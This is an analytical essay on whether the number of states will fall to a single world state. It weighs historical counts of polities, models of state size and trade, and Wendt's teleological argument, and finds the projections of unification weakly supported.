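Empires also grew in jumps, which smooth curves hide. Chase-Dunn objected that Carneiro's line should look like a staircase, with ups and downs on every step. Empires rose and fell for centuries without getting much larger, and then one appeared that was far bigger than any before it. Taagepera identified three such jumps, around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600.

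No polity much larger than 10,000 square kilometres is known from before 3000 BC. Upper and Lower Egypt were each about ten times that size, and together they covered 250,000 square kilometres. For more than two thousand years after that, no empire exceeded 1.1 million. Then the Achaemenid kings of Persia built one of 5.5 million, and the largest empire has never since been smaller than 2.3 million. The most recent jump led to the British Empire, which covered 35 million square kilometres in 1925 and brought the effective number of polities by area down to 9, the lowest ever.

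Taagepera and Nemčok connect these phases with changes in the speed of messages. A ruler who hears of a revolt only after several months can do little about it, so an empire's size depends partly on how quickly news and orders travel. The Persians set up relay stations to carry messages faster. Much later, the magnetic compass helped European ships cross oceans, and the telegraph let the government in London send orders to India almost at once.

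The explanation is plausible, but the timing doesn't fit the last jump very well. Taagepera's own data show Spain with 7.1 million square kilometres by 1640 and Russia with 14 million by 1689, some 150 years before the telegraph. The British Empire then fell apart while communications were still improving. He mentions other causes for the jump around 600 BC, including light cavalry and better control of provincial governors. Light cavalry reached China about four hundred years later, when the state of Qin used it to conquer its rivals. To control the provinces, Chinese emperors divided each one's affairs among three officials who watched one another, and rulers moved officials around to keep them from building up local power.

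It is unclear how many jumps there were. Taagepera is unsure about the one around 1600. The British Empire surpassed the Mongol Empire in area by no more than the Mongol Empire had surpassed the Caliphate, and no jump is visible in population. *Upward Sweeps of Empire and City Growth* lists five jumps, counting the Islamic and Mongol empires separately. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* counts twenty-four since the early Bronze Age by looking for record-breaking empires in each of five regions. Three jumps in five thousand years are too few to establish a cause, and the longer lists include empires that had no obvious advantage in communications. Taagepera notes that Genghis Khan's technology and political organisation were not very different from those of the Persians 1,700 years earlier.

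If faster messages were the main reason states grew, this explanation supports the projections less than it seems to. An order can already reach any government office on Earth in seconds, so faster messages can do almost nothing more to enlarge states. Distance no longer prevents a world state, as a supporter could point out, but removing this obstacle does not push anyone towards unification, and the curve will continue upwards only if something keeps driving states to unify.

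Empires have also not become more durable as they have become larger. Taagepera examined 78 large polities that had already risen and fallen and measured how long each stayed above half its peak size. The median was 130 years, with no upward or downward trend over five millennia. Polities that expanded quickly tended to shrink sooner, though the connection was weak.

Separate regions show a similar pattern over their history. David Wilkinson, whose research Chase-Dunn summarises, found about 23 cases in which one empire conquered all its significant rivals within a connected group of states. These empires lasted about 200 years on average. He also found 32 systems of competing states, and the fifteen he could date lasted about 380 years on average. The present one, which he traces back to AD 235, has lasted the longest. Chase-Dunn suspects that some of these systems consisted of one or two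 huge empires with a few neighbours, which would mean that Wilkinson overestimated how long truly divided systems last.

Wilkinson's list is probably better evidence for a world state than any of the fitted curves, because it shows that groups of independent states have repeatedly come under a single ruler. It also shows that most of these groups later divided again. Even if the number of polities falls to one in the year 4600, the resulting world state could last only a century or two.

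### Forecasts from archaeology and population

Archaeological data can replace guesses about how many villages once existed. Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, used all 289 cases in the *Outline of Archaeological Traditions*, a catalogue of ancient cultures for comparative research. They found that political integration had increased over 12,000 years along a quadratic curve, whose slope changes steadily with time. They extended the curve and concluded that a world state would likely appear by AD 5000.

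Their date is close to those from Taagepera's population curves, but this is weak confirmation because both methods describe the same long change from villages to empires and extend it thousands of years beyond the data. Forecasting from a scale of political integration also requires deciding where a world state would belong on it, when the scale was built from societies that were nothing like one. The subtitle, *An Exercise in Archaeomancy*, compares the work to divination, and Peregrine and colleagues acknowledge potential problems with their method and theory.

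Robert Graber, whose work Widdowson drew on, asked in the same issue of *Cross-Cultural Research* whether a world state was just a matter of time, and proposed an alternative based on population pressure. This is an improvement in principle, because population pressure might cause polities to merge and time alone does not.

Taken literally, though, his rule that societies become fewer in proportion as population density rises makes a world state very remote. To reduce 193 polities to one, the world's population would have to grow 193-fold, to about 1.5 trillion. If population levels off, the number of polities should too. The rule also predicts a much smaller decline than the one that has occurred. Since about 3200 BC, the world's population has grown nearly 600-fold, from around 14 million to more than eight billion, while the number of polities has fallen by a factor of 5,000, from perhaps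 a million to about 200. Population growth may have contributed to the decline, but something else must have caused much of it.

### A trend is not a law

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* that forecasts of this kind mistake a trend for a law, which states what happens whenever certain conditions hold. A trend only describes what happened during a particular period, and even one that has lasted for millennia can reverse within a few years if the conditions behind it change.

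By Carneiro's 1978 figures, the number of polities at least tripled between 9000 BC and 1000 BC, as villages grew, split and spread into empty land. Someone who knew these figures in 1000 BC and extended the trend would have expected about 900,000 polities today. They could not have predicted from eight thousand years of steady growth that the number was about to fall as the empty land ran out.

Popper also argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, since anyone who could fully describe a discovery in advance would already have made it. This is a serious difficulty for the projection if faster messages allow larger empires. A Persian official who knew exactly how relay stations held the empire together still could not have foreseen the telegraph.

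In *Upward Sweeps in The Historical Evolution of World-Systems*, Chase-Dunn (2005) expects the growth of states to lead "probably eventually" to a single world state, but says that claims of inevitability have no place in science.

The best reply to Popper is that a trend with a known cause can support a forecast. Anyone who sees a bath filling and the tap still running can sensibly forecast that it will overflow, even though there is no law that baths overflow. Popper could accept this, since he allowed that people can explain trends and insisted only that a forecast depends on the conditions behind the trend continuing. So a defender of the projections has to identify what has been reducing the number of polities and show that it still operates.

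Carneiro attributed the decline in the number of polities to competition. Chase-Dunn reports that he called this the "principle of competitive exclusion", an ecological term for one species displacing another that needs the same resources. Chase-Dunn thinks Carneiro overlooks a change in how states compete. For thousands of years, a state on the edge of a region occasionally conquered the older states at its centre and united them. In modern Europe, by his account, coalitions defeated the powers that tried this. The Dutch Republic, Britain and the United States each became the leading power without annexing their main rivals.

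Chase-Dunn discusses two explanations. Wilkinson and others think European states learned to ally against any state that threatened to conquer the rest. Chase-Dunn gives more weight to capitalism, which made trade and production a better route to wealth than conquest and created rich states strong enough to stop would-be conquerors. If either explanation is right, a condition that helped earlier empires grow changed about four centuries ago, and a curve fitted to five thousand years of data barely reflects that change.

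The reply to Popper is therefore sound, but it does not support the projected dates. A defender can still argue that competition will lead to unification by some other route, but could not use the old rate of conquest to estimate how long that would take. Taagepera acknowledged this weakness, writing that nobody had yet expressed the mechanisms behind the trend in quantitative form and that, until someone did, the best option was to extrapolate from all the available history, "very skeptically".

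## Why the number of states has also risen

The number of states more than tripled during the twentieth century, which poses a problem for anyone who expects it to fall to one. The size of the problem depends on how many states there were before then, and until recently nobody had a good count. The standard list comes from the Correlates of War Project, an academic programme that collects data on wars. According to its *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024), a country qualified before 1920 only if it had more than 500,000 people and both Britain and France kept diplomatic missions there. By that test the world had 23 states in 1820, all in Europe and the Americas.

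The political scientists Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths searched for states missing from the record. They started from a book about the postage stamps of nineteenth-century states that no longer exist, as Griffiths (2025) recalls in *Colonization*. To be included in their International System(s) Dataset, a state needs autonomy over a particular population and sovereignty that other governments either acknowledge or do not contest. The first version also required a population of 100,000. Butcher and Griffiths (2020) lowered this threshold to 10,000 and searched more thoroughly for *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2*, which raised the number of states on record since 1816 from 363 to 482.

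| Year | States | List |
|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 23 | Correlates of War |
| 1820 | 125 | Butcher and Griffiths, first version |
| 1820 | about 219 | Butcher and Griffiths, later count |
| 1912 | 51 | Butcher and Griffiths, first version |
| 1945 | 64 | Butcher and Griffiths, first version |
| 2011 | 195 | Butcher and Griffiths, first version |

The figure of 219 appears in *Before Colonization*, an Asian Review of Books review of Butcher and Griffiths's 2025 book. The figure of 125 comes from the 2021 revision of the paper by Gancia and colleagues, and the last three figures come from student notes at Knowt on an article by Griffiths. Other lists differ a little. Muro and Woertz's *Introduction* (2017), for example, gives 74 independent countries for 1945.

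Combining the two versions of the dataset is less risky than it looks, because only two of the 120 states that the later version added (Jabal Shammar in Arabia and the Sultanate of Aussa in the Horn of Africa) lasted beyond 1911. Lowering the population threshold therefore greatly changes the figure for 1820 but has little effect on the later ones. The number of states fell by about three quarters in the century before the First World War, then rose almost to its earlier level.

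A list that leaves out Africa and Asia shows no such dip. Papanikos (2026), in *The Long Run Trend in Sovereign State Proliferation*, counts 36 states in 1820 and 195 in 2020. He attributes the rise to human development, which he thinks makes statehood cheaper and self-rule more valuable. He may be right about recent decades, but a series that starts at 36 must omit most of the states that Butcher and Griffiths found. Much of the growth he explains therefore comes from states that lost their independence and later regained it, such as Korea, Cambodia and Fiji, which were all states in the nineteenth century.

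The choice of 1820 as the starting year also affects the trend. According to the review, the number of states in South Asia rose sharply during the eighteenth century as the Mughal Empire retreated, so a series that began earlier would start with a rise. The threshold of 10,000 people also excludes the Kuikuru and every other independent village, which Carneiro did count. States kept absorbing such villages throughout the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, so his total may have kept falling while the number of states recovered. His long-term trend could therefore still hold, but nearly all the villages are now gone, and any further decline would have to come from mergers among states.

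### Where the new states came from

E-International Relations' *The State of Secession in International Politics* counts 131 states born since 1945. The break-up of three communist federations, the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia, produced 21 of today's states between 1990 and 2008, according to the *List of modern sovereign states by date of formation*. A handful of others, such as Bangladesh, Eritrea and South Sudan, seceded from countries that continued without them. Most of the remaining hundred or so came out of overseas empires. Forty-one current states gained sovereignty from Britain or France between 1956 and 1966, and *Status of the World's Nations* counts 14 from French Africa in 1960 alone.

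This division is rough, because the categories are partly legal inventions. *Who Counts?* (Griffiths 2017) calls decolonisation and dissolution "merely secession by another name", since every new state takes territory from an existing one. The difference between dissolution and secession can be slight. In their dataset, Griffiths and Butcher classify Hungary's exit from Austria-Hungary as a dissolution, because the empire vanished, but Belarus's exit from the Soviet Union as a secession, because they regard Russia as the same state under another name. Under that rule, most of the former Soviet republics would be reclassified as cases of secession.

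Governments care about the labels because a state that lets one region go has to worry about the next. It will usually consent only if it can present the departing region as a special case. Griffiths uses this to explain why Russia fought long wars to keep Chechnya, which was worth little, while the Czechs let Slovakia leave peacefully. Decolonisation applied the same logic across the world, giving independence only to the top-level administrative units of overseas empires, however arbitrary their borders. This rule allowed Nigeria to leave Britain but did not allow Biafra, a region of Nigeria, to secede in turn.

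Such a rule was bound to run out of candidates, and it has. PolGeoNow (2025) reported in January that the United Nations had admitted no new member since South Sudan in 2011. Demand for statehood remained, since Griffiths counted 55 active secessionist movements in 2011. According to the notes at Knowt, he had projected in an earlier article that if post-war growth continued, there would be 281 states by 2050 and 384 by 2100. That is a little over two new states a year, so more than 25 should have appeared between South Sudan's admission and January 2025. So far, extrapolating the recent rise has predicted the number of states no better than extrapolating the long decline.

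### The rarity of conquest

New states could multiply after 1945 partly because their neighbours did not absorb them. Between 1820 and 1912, the number of states fell by nearly two a year. Griffiths blames European colonialism for most of this "state death", the political scientist Tanisha Fazal's term for a state's loss of its sovereignty. According to E-International Relations, changes in military technology and a growing prohibition on conquest have almost ended state death since 1945. The few exceptions are North Vietnam's takeover of South Vietnam in 1975 and Iraq's annexation of Kuwait in 1990, which a coalition led by the United States reversed within seven months.

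*Secession and the invisible hand of the international system* (2014) argues that states stopped expanding and began to shrink in 1945, for several reasons. Nuclear weapons protected the great powers better than extra territory did. Rivalry among many great powers gave way to the Cold War between two. Governments came to regard borders as fixed, and an open world economy gave them less need to own the places that supplied raw materials or bought exports. These changes made holding land less valuable, so governments became more willing to let regions leave.

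Russia's war against Ukraine has weakened part of this case. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, invaded the rest of the country in 2022 and declared four more regions annexed that autumn. The prohibition on taking territory by force is evidently much weaker than it seemed in the 1990s. President Trump undermined it further in 2025 by declining to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark. But the finding about state death concerns whole states, and Russia has not abolished Ukraine. Its first assault was aimed at Kyiv and failed, and it has since suffered enormous losses to take parts of a much weaker neighbour. The war is good evidence that governments will still fight for land, but it is also evidence against the idea that one of them could conquer all the rest.

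Lists of recognised states also miss some conquests. In 2023 Azerbaijan's army overran Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian enclave that had governed itself for three decades without recognition, and nearly all of its people fled. War had ended a polity in Carneiro's sense, but the number of recognised states did not change. The exodus also fits an older pattern from his theory, in which defeated people leave instead of submitting if they have somewhere to go.

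There is also slight evidence of voluntary union. The Correlates of War list removes four states in 1990, when the two Germanys merged and the two Yemens did too. Carneiro held that societies never willingly give up their sovereignty, so East Germany counts against his claim. However, both mergers joined people who already considered themselves one nation, and Yemen was fighting a civil war within four years.

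### The cheapest number of states

The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore analyzed the number of states by weighing the advantages of size against its drawbacks. A large state spreads the expense of government over many taxpayers, but it also applies one set of policies to people who want different things. The best size balances the savings against the loss these people bear, which is called the heterogeneity cost.

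In a simple version of their model, the world's population is spread evenly along a line of length one. The farther apart two people live, the more the policies they want differ. Each state has its government at its midpoint, and each person loses *a* for every unit of distance from it. Every government costs *k* to run, however many people it serves.

If there are *N* equal states, each is 1/*N* long. A person at the centre is at distance zero from the government and a person at the border is at distance 1/(2*N*), so the average distance is 1/(4*N*). The total cost to the world is therefore

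*C* = *kN* + *a*/(4*N*)

One more state adds *k* to the cost of governments and saves roughly *a*/(4*N*²) by bringing government closer to people. The total is lowest when these are equal, so *k* = *a*/(4*N*²), which rearranges to

*N* = ½√(*a*/*k*)

With *a* = 1 and *k* = 0.0001, the square root is 100 and the cheapest number of states is 50. If *k*, the cost of a government, falls to a quarter of that value, the square root doubles to 200 and the number of states doubles to 100. Quadrupling *a* would have the same effect.

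Under the same formula, one state costs *k* + *a*/4 and two cost 2*k* + *a*/8, so a single state is cheaper only if *k* is more than an eighth of *a*. For that to happen in the example with 50 states, the fixed cost of government would have to rise 1,250-fold, or people's differences would have to matter 1,250 times less. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured *a* and *k* for the world as a whole. But in the model, a world state is cheapest only when governments are very expensive or people want nearly the same things.

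People at the borders would choose even smaller states. They live 1/(2*N*) from their government, so their own cost is *kN* + *a*/(2*N*), which is lowest at *N* = √(*a*/2*k*), or about 71 states in the example. Alesina and Spolaore concluded that if people vote on borders and nobody compensates those at the edges, democracy will produce more countries than the number with the lowest overall cost. An empire can ignore the people at its edges. This is one explanation for why the number of states rose as democracy spread, but it cannot explain why Britain's colonies left, since most of them had never had a vote in Britain.

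Borders also hinder trade, because merchants on either side face different laws, currencies and tariffs. A country that trades little with others is limited to its own market. If Luxembourg were closed to trade, it would have to build its own cars for a few hundred thousand customers, but with open trade it can sell financial services to the whole of Europe and buy cars with the proceeds. Alesina and Spolaore, working with Romain Wacziarg, added trade to their theory in 2000 and concluded that freer trade should lead to more countries, because it removes one of the main advantages of being large. Security has a similar effect, since a small state with a strong ally or no aggressive neighbours can do without a large army.

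### From empires to unions

The explanation that more trade always means smaller states does not fit the nineteenth century. Trade grew from about 2 per cent of world output in 1820 to 8 per cent a century later, and over roughly the same period the number of countries fell by more than half. The explanation does fit the period after the Second World War, when trade grew again, to over 20 per cent by 2010, and the number of countries tripled.

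Gancia and colleagues, in the working paper from Pompeu Fabra University, try to explain both. They distinguish two jobs that governments do. The first is regulating markets by enforcing contracts and setting economic rules, which they assume people everywhere want done in much the same way. The second is providing services such as schools and welfare, about which people disagree. A single government can do both jobs, or countries can provide the services while an international union above them regulates the market. Having two levels takes more resources because they need to coordinate.

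While transport is expensive, there is little trade to gain, so countries don't form a union. As railways and steamships make transport cheaper, borders obstruct more trade, and at first the easiest remedy is to have fewer of them. Countries grow, and a rising share of their people live under schools and laws that don't suit them. Eventually this discontent becomes a greater burden than a second level of government would be. The world then shifts to small countries inside a large common market.

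In another version of the model, some regions are strong enough to conquer others. For a time they gain from conquest, because an empire opens markets and lets them impose their preferences. As the market that everyone needs keeps growing, fighting for it becomes more expensive than negotiating, and a union replaces the empires. If the strong regions trade more easily with one another than with the rest, they form a regional union first and admit others later.

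Gancia and colleagues found patterns in data since 1870 that match this story. Before international unions existed, growth in trade predicted that countries would gain territory. Afterwards it predicted the reverse, and countries that joined unions tended to shrink. The newer count of states also supports their account, because it starts at 219 in 1820 and so shows a steeper nineteenth-century decline. Still, the world has moved from empires to unions only once, and two world wars, the invention of nuclear weapons and colonial revolts, among other events, happened at about the same time. The model was also built to fit this reversal after it had happened, so it deserves less credit than if it had predicted it.

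If the model is right, growing trade supports only part of the case for world unity, because it pushes the rules of commerce towards a single authority but most other functions of government towards smaller ones. In the model, if government cost nothing, the ideal arrangement would be one union regulating markets for the entire planet and a separate government for every locality.

### The United Nations and the European Union

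Someone who expects a world state could reply that unification is happening above the level of countries, so counting countries misses it. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* takes this view, citing international organisations as part of the trend towards larger polities. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* calls the United Nations, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization a "proto-state". It uses the prefix because members of the United Nations can fight each other and remain members, whereas the provinces of a federation may not make war on one another.

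The United Nations has also done much to keep states separate. Its Charter gave colonies and minorities legal terms in which to demand independence. A seat in the General Assembly has become the usual proof that a country exists, and for the period since the UN was founded, the Correlates of War Project has accepted membership as sufficient for statehood. Fazal and Griffiths (2014), in *Membership Has Its Privileges*, argue that changes in international security, economics and norms since 1945 have made statehood more valuable, and that this is one reason more groups seek it. The European Union can have a similar effect. The Pompeu Fabra model implies that Scotland or Catalonia would give up less by becoming independent if it expected to stay in the single market.

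Countries have recently both left and joined international bodies. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the Economic Community of West African States in January 2025, and the United States left the World Health Organization a year later. Timor-Leste joined the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in October 2025, and Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026. How the governments left is more informative than a count of arrivals and departures, because these bodies differ so much in importance. Each departing government gave notice, and nobody sent troops to stop it. By contrast, Griffiths estimates that half of all civil wars since 1945 have involved secession from a state.

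By this test, neither organisation is close to being a state. The European Union is the closer of the two, since its courts overrule national law on many subjects, but Britain left it by following a procedure in the Union's own treaty. Loose associations sometimes become states. The thirteen American states replaced a weak league with a federal government in the 1780s, and when eleven states tried to leave in 1861, that government fought to keep them. The United Nations and the European Union could therefore still lead to unification. So far, though, their members have mostly given up control over trade, money and regulation while keeping control over their armies, which a world state would need.

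### Cycles, jumps and fractured land

Even before modern trade, growth in the size of polities was far from steady. Christopher Chase-Dunn, the sociologist who criticized Carneiro's projection, and his colleagues have measured this growth by dividing the past into networks of states that fought and allied with one another, such as Mesopotamia, Egypt and East Asia, and tracking the size of the largest state in each. *Power and Size* (Chase-Dunn and Inoue 2017) calls any rise in that size an upswing, and a peak more than a third higher than the average of the previous three peaks an upsweep. Across five networks, it reports 59 upswings and 22 upsweeps, along with 58 downswings and 19 large declines.

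On this view, periods in which large polities break up are normal and occur in nearly every network. Chase-Dunn and Inoue use "upsurge" for a jump to a new size that does not last. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* counts the growth of the modern colonial empires, of which Britain's was the largest, as an upsweep. But no state has come near the British Empire's size since, and if none ever does, "upsurge" will be the better term for that growth.

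In their data, large polities grew over time in most of the networks, though there was almost no trend in South Asia between 400 BC and AD 1000. But the concentration of power within the networks, which matters more for a world state, showed no long-term trend. They measured it on a scale devised by David Wilkinson, which runs from zero, where no state stands out, to six, where one empire rules everybody. The systems grew along with the states in them, and the strongest state came no closer to dominating its rivals. The coding has gaps, particularly for the network that grew out of the Near East to include Europe, where it stops at 700 BC. As far as they go, the data suggest that growth in the size of states is poor evidence of progress towards a single one.

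Networks also differed in how often one state united them, with the best-known contrast being between China and Europe. Jared Diamond attributed it to "fractured land", arguing that mountains, forests and a jagged coastline protected Europe's states from one another, while China had few such barriers. The economic historian Philip Hoffman objected that over 37 per cent of modern China is mountainous, compared with little more than 10 per cent of Europe. Others complained that the theory made history look predetermined, when China has also been divided for long periods.

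Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, tested the idea with a computer model. They divided the map into small cells, gave each one its real terrain and farming potential, and let neighbouring states go to war. Chance affected when wars broke out and who won. Over many runs, China usually united and Europe usually settled into several medium-sized states.

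The location of the mountains mattered. The Alps and Pyrenees separate Italy and Spain from the rest of Europe, leaving several regions of similar strength. China's mountains lie mostly in the south and west, away from the great northern plain, whose rulers could become strong enough to conquer the rest. In the model by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, either the terrain or the location of good farmland was enough to make China unite faster than Europe. The two united at similar speeds only when both factors were removed.

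Applied to the whole planet, this reasoning suggests continued division. North America, Europe, India and eastern China are all rich and populous, oceans or mountains separate them, and none is strong enough relative to the others to play the role of the northern plain. The comparison is loose, since the model concerns farming societies and armies on foot. Ships and aircraft have made distance matter much less, and a country's strength now depends more on its industry than on its soil. But the general point that systems tend to unite when one region can outmatch all the others together does not depend on farming, so anyone who forecasts world unification has to identify that region.

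### A pause or a change of causes

The rise in the number of states since 1914 may be a pause in a decline that has lasted more than three thousand years, or the causes of that decline may have stopped operating. The data cannot show which explanation is correct. At Carneiro's average rate, which halves the number of states every 309 years, the 219 states of 1820 would have fallen to about 138 by now. The actual number is about 40 per cent higher, but this difference is small compared with the tenfold swings in Taagepera's data.

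Those who see the rise as a pause in a longer trend toward fewer states have a reasonable explanation for the rise itself. European empires conquered much of Africa and Asia in a few decades and often governed it lightly, through local rulers. The number of states, which was lowest in 1912, therefore made the world look more united than it was, and decolonisation corrected this. The increase has stopped now that few colonies are left, and the older trend could resume.

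That account leaves out conquest, which drove the older trend if Carneiro was right. Conquest of whole states has nearly ceased, for reasons unrelated to the supply of colonies. War also produced larger states less reliably than he thought. Griffiths reports that in nineteenth-century West Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia, war and trade more often weakened central rule and broke states up than strengthened them. The pepper trade, for example, made dozens of minor rulers on the coast of Sumatra rich enough to escape the control of the Sultan of Aceh. Butcher and Griffiths think this happened because rulers in these regions could not move soldiers, goods and orders cheaply. Where rulers could, as in Europe, war and trade did more to strengthen central rule. Someone who believes in the trend might find this encouraging, since moving things is cheap almost everywhere today, but it also means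 that war's effect on the size of states always depended on other conditions.

The evidence favours a change of causes over a pause in the growth of states. Nuclear deterrence, open trade and the rule against conquest explain both why small states survive and why large ones stopped growing, while a pause explains only the second. Almost no states have appeared or disappeared since 2011. None of the new conditions has to last. Higher trade barriers would make small states poorer, and a return of conquest would put them in danger, so the number of states could start to fall again. Even a large fall could stop at a few nuclear powers, each with a large market of its own and no safe way to conquer the others.

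## Wendt's claim that the system of states has an end state

Wendt argues that the system of states has a direction of its own, much as a growing animal does. He wants this claim to hold even if the number of states stops falling for a century or two, which would undermine a forecast based on counting states. He spends about a quarter of his 2003 article defending this kind of explanation because, by his account, social scientists who agree on little else treat the word "teleological" as a decisive criticism and see no need to say why.

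A teleological explanation explains a process by the end it leads to. Aristotle called such an end the final cause, one of four kinds of cause that Wendt illustrates with the building of a house. The workmen's labour is the efficient cause, the bricks and mortar are the material cause, the blueprint is the formal cause, and the purposes of the people building it are the final cause. Most modern scientists recognise only efficient causes, which come before their effects, but Wendt thinks a complete explanation needs all four kinds.

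Critics often complain that Wendt's argument makes the future cause the past. Wendt replies that the causes are conditions that already exist, which rule out most of the paths a process could take. A thermostat set to 20 degrees works this way. Its present setting, not the room's future warmth, switches the boiler on and off until the room is warm. Someone who knew the setting could predict the final temperature without tracing every movement of the air.

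Such a process doesn't need a purpose either, just as a puppy grows into a dog without trying to. Wendt treats individual states as having goals, but he avoids attributing a goal to the world system as a whole, so his theory does not require anyone to want a world state.

### Where the direction comes from

Wendt starts with self-organisation theory, which explains how order can arise when the parts of a system follow only local rules. One of his examples is a model of racial segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose that in an all-white neighbourhood one family will leave when the first black family arrives, another when there are two, and so on. The first arrival causes one departure, a second black family takes the empty house, and that causes the next departure. The neighbourhood ends up entirely black, although almost every white family would have been content with a mixed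 one. This is positive feedback, in which each change encourages more of the same. Negative feedback pushes a system back to where it was, as when states ally against one that grows too strong.

Conditions that hold across the whole system also limit what its parts can do, which Wendt calls downward causation. He takes an example from Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, who argued that under anarchy, states that fail to balance against powerful rivals disappear. The survivors are states that balance, whether or not any of them meant to create a balance of power.

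Wendt argues that instability gives the process its direction, since feedback can lead almost anywhere and system-wide limits mostly preserve what already exists. The limits never control everything, so the parts sometimes threaten the whole arrangement. If the arrangement survives, it does so by adding rules, which work until new trouble appears. Wendt calls each temporarily stable arrangement a local attractor, and counts today's territorial states among them. The process stops only at an arrangement that creates no further trouble of its own. He applies this scheme in five stages, from a war of all against all to a world state.

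Wendt claims more than Deudney does because he thinks anarchy itself produces advances in weapons, while Deudney treats them as coming from outside the system of states. A fearful state arms, its neighbours arm in response, and any state that invents a better weapon forces the rest to copy it or perish. In his view, war therefore becomes more destructive for as long as anarchy lasts, and this will eventually bring anarchy to an end. Wendt is probably right that rivalry speeds up invention, but rivals also invent better defences, and he gives no reason why attack must always stay ahead of defence.

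### Other ways a system can end up

A fixed-point attractor is only one of four kinds that Wendt lists. A system with a periodic attractor repeats the same cycle forever. A system with a quasi-periodic attractor almost repeats itself, but never exactly, and one with a chaotic attractor stays within limits without settling into a pattern.

A single equation can produce several of these when it is applied repeatedly to a number *x* between 0 and 1, replacing *x* with *rx*(1 − *x*) each time. If *r* is 2.5, the number settles at 0.6 wherever it started. If *r* is 3.2, it ends up alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80, from almost any starting point. If *r* is 3.9, it jumps about without settling. So we can't tell what kind of end a system has, or whether it comes to rest at all, just from knowing that it feeds back on itself.

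Wendt acknowledges that Waltz's permanent balance of power would also be a fixed point. Kant and Hegel, too, reasoned teleologically and arrived at a world of many states. Wendt also considers a periodic attractor, in which anarchy and world states alternate. History somewhat supports this possibility, since the empires on Wilkinson's list that united their regions lasted only about 200 years on average. Wendt would say that empires fall because they deny their subjects equal recognition, and that a world state which granted it would last. That may be true, but it is a claim about what people want. Teleological reasoning alone cannot establish whether the system leads to a world state, a balance of power or an endless cycle.

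### An embryo without parents

Wendt's model of a process with a fixed end is the growth of an embryo into an adult, which happens unless disease or death interrupts it. Biologists can say this confidently because they have watched it happen many times. Wendt admits that nobody can be as confident about world politics, because there is only one world system and it has not yet matured.

Wendt's comparison with a developing embryo also has a weakness that he doesn't discuss. He distinguishes his approach from backward-looking explanations based on natural selection, such as that zebras have stripes because striped ancestors survived better. Selection of that kind needs a population, so he sets it aside. But selection is also the reason embryos develop so reliably. A puppy inherits its genes from a long line of dogs that all grew up and bred. The system of states has no ancestors that grew into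 world states, so whatever guides it must come from anarchy and from rules that states have adopted. These may well push in one direction, but their past record is weak evidence of where they finally lead.

Wendt's exception for outside shocks raises a similar problem. With only one system to observe, it is hard to say which disasters are outside shocks and which are part of the system's normal working. The important case is nuclear war, which states would fight with weapons that, on Wendt's own account, anarchy drove them to build. If such a war destroyed civilisation, the system would have failed from within, and he could not dismiss the failure as an outside shock. He discusses a regional nuclear war, but mainly as a catastrophe whose memory might bring survivors together.

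Other critics accept much of the process Wendt describes but reject its end state. *The Peace of Westphalia and the World State* (Fischer 2012), a master's thesis, reports Paul Hartzog's objection that Wendt has described teleonomy, which means behaviour that looks goal-directed but comes from feedback alone. A 2004 response to Wendt, later posted by the P2P Foundation as *Panarchy Is What We Make Of It*, also offers a "teleonomic theory" in which a world state is not inevitable. The distinction matters because instability explains why states abandon an arrangement, but not which arrangement they adopt next.

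### The evidence Wendt accepts

Wendt's evidence is the historical record, the formation of existing states and computer simulations. For the historical record, he relies mainly on Carneiro's count. In a later talk, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (2015), he said his opponents would have to explain why political consolidation should stop, perhaps with two states left. He didn't find that plausible. Yet two nuclear powers could deter each other for a very long time, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for four decades.

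In the same talk he also cited the growth of the European Union and the increasing use of the United Nations to authorise force, as in the Gulf War, Bosnia and Libya, though he admitted that Kosovo and Iraq were exceptions. Britain voted to leave the Union the following year, and in 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine without UN authorisation. Wendt allows for such setbacks, but these trends were recent, and within a few years they looked much weaker.

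The formation of existing states is a smaller version of the same process, because each was once a collection of separate communities. If Wendt is right, the struggle for recognition should explain at least part of how they formed. He fairly warns that regions are more exposed to outside shocks than the world as a whole. A more serious problem is that existing states are all cases where unification succeeded. To learn whether groups of polities tend to unite, a historian would also have to study the groups that never united and the unions that fell apart, such as Yugoslavia.

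Fischer also argues that nobody in early modern Europe, where territorial states competed with city-states and confederations, could have known that the territorial state would win. Wendt writes that the territorial state's victory must have been inevitable if his theory is correct, but he doesn't argue the point because his theory doesn't depend on it. Fischer's evidence suggests that the process looks inevitable mainly in hindsight, but it doesn't refute Wendt, since people can fail to foresee an inevitable result.

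Wendt cites simulations by the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman, from a 1997 book on emerging states and a 2001 paper that models the peace among democracies as a process of selection. Wendt takes from them that anarchy tends to develop in particular directions. He also cites the 2001 paper to support his claim that states that stand by one another survive better than those that don't, and so gradually fill the system.

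This usefully supports one step in his argument, the spread of lasting alliances, but it falls well short of showing convergence on a single state. Kant expected a peace among democracies, and the members of such a peace remain sovereign. Wendt also acknowledges that Cederman's work does not cover the struggle for recognition, and he reports no simulation that ended in a world state. Turchin and Gavrilets, who simulated conquest, did not describe a run that ended that way either. A proper test of Wendt's theory would need simulated states that seek recognition as well as security. The designer would have to decide how strongly they seek recognition, and that choice might largely determine the result.

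### What could count against it

Wendt's theory allows for long reversals, so even a doubling of the number of states over the next century would not refute it. He counts both the long fall in the number of states and the rise since 1945 as evidence for his theory. The rise supports it, he argues, because most people in 1945 lived in empires that did not recognise them as full subjects, and peoples must win recognition before they can freely bind themselves to something larger.

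That is less evasive than it seems. If unions imposed by force break up and unions formed by consent last, then a rise in the number of states prepares the way for a more lasting fall. But this implies that former colonies, having won recognition, should become increasingly willing to share control of their armies, and there is little sign of that so far.

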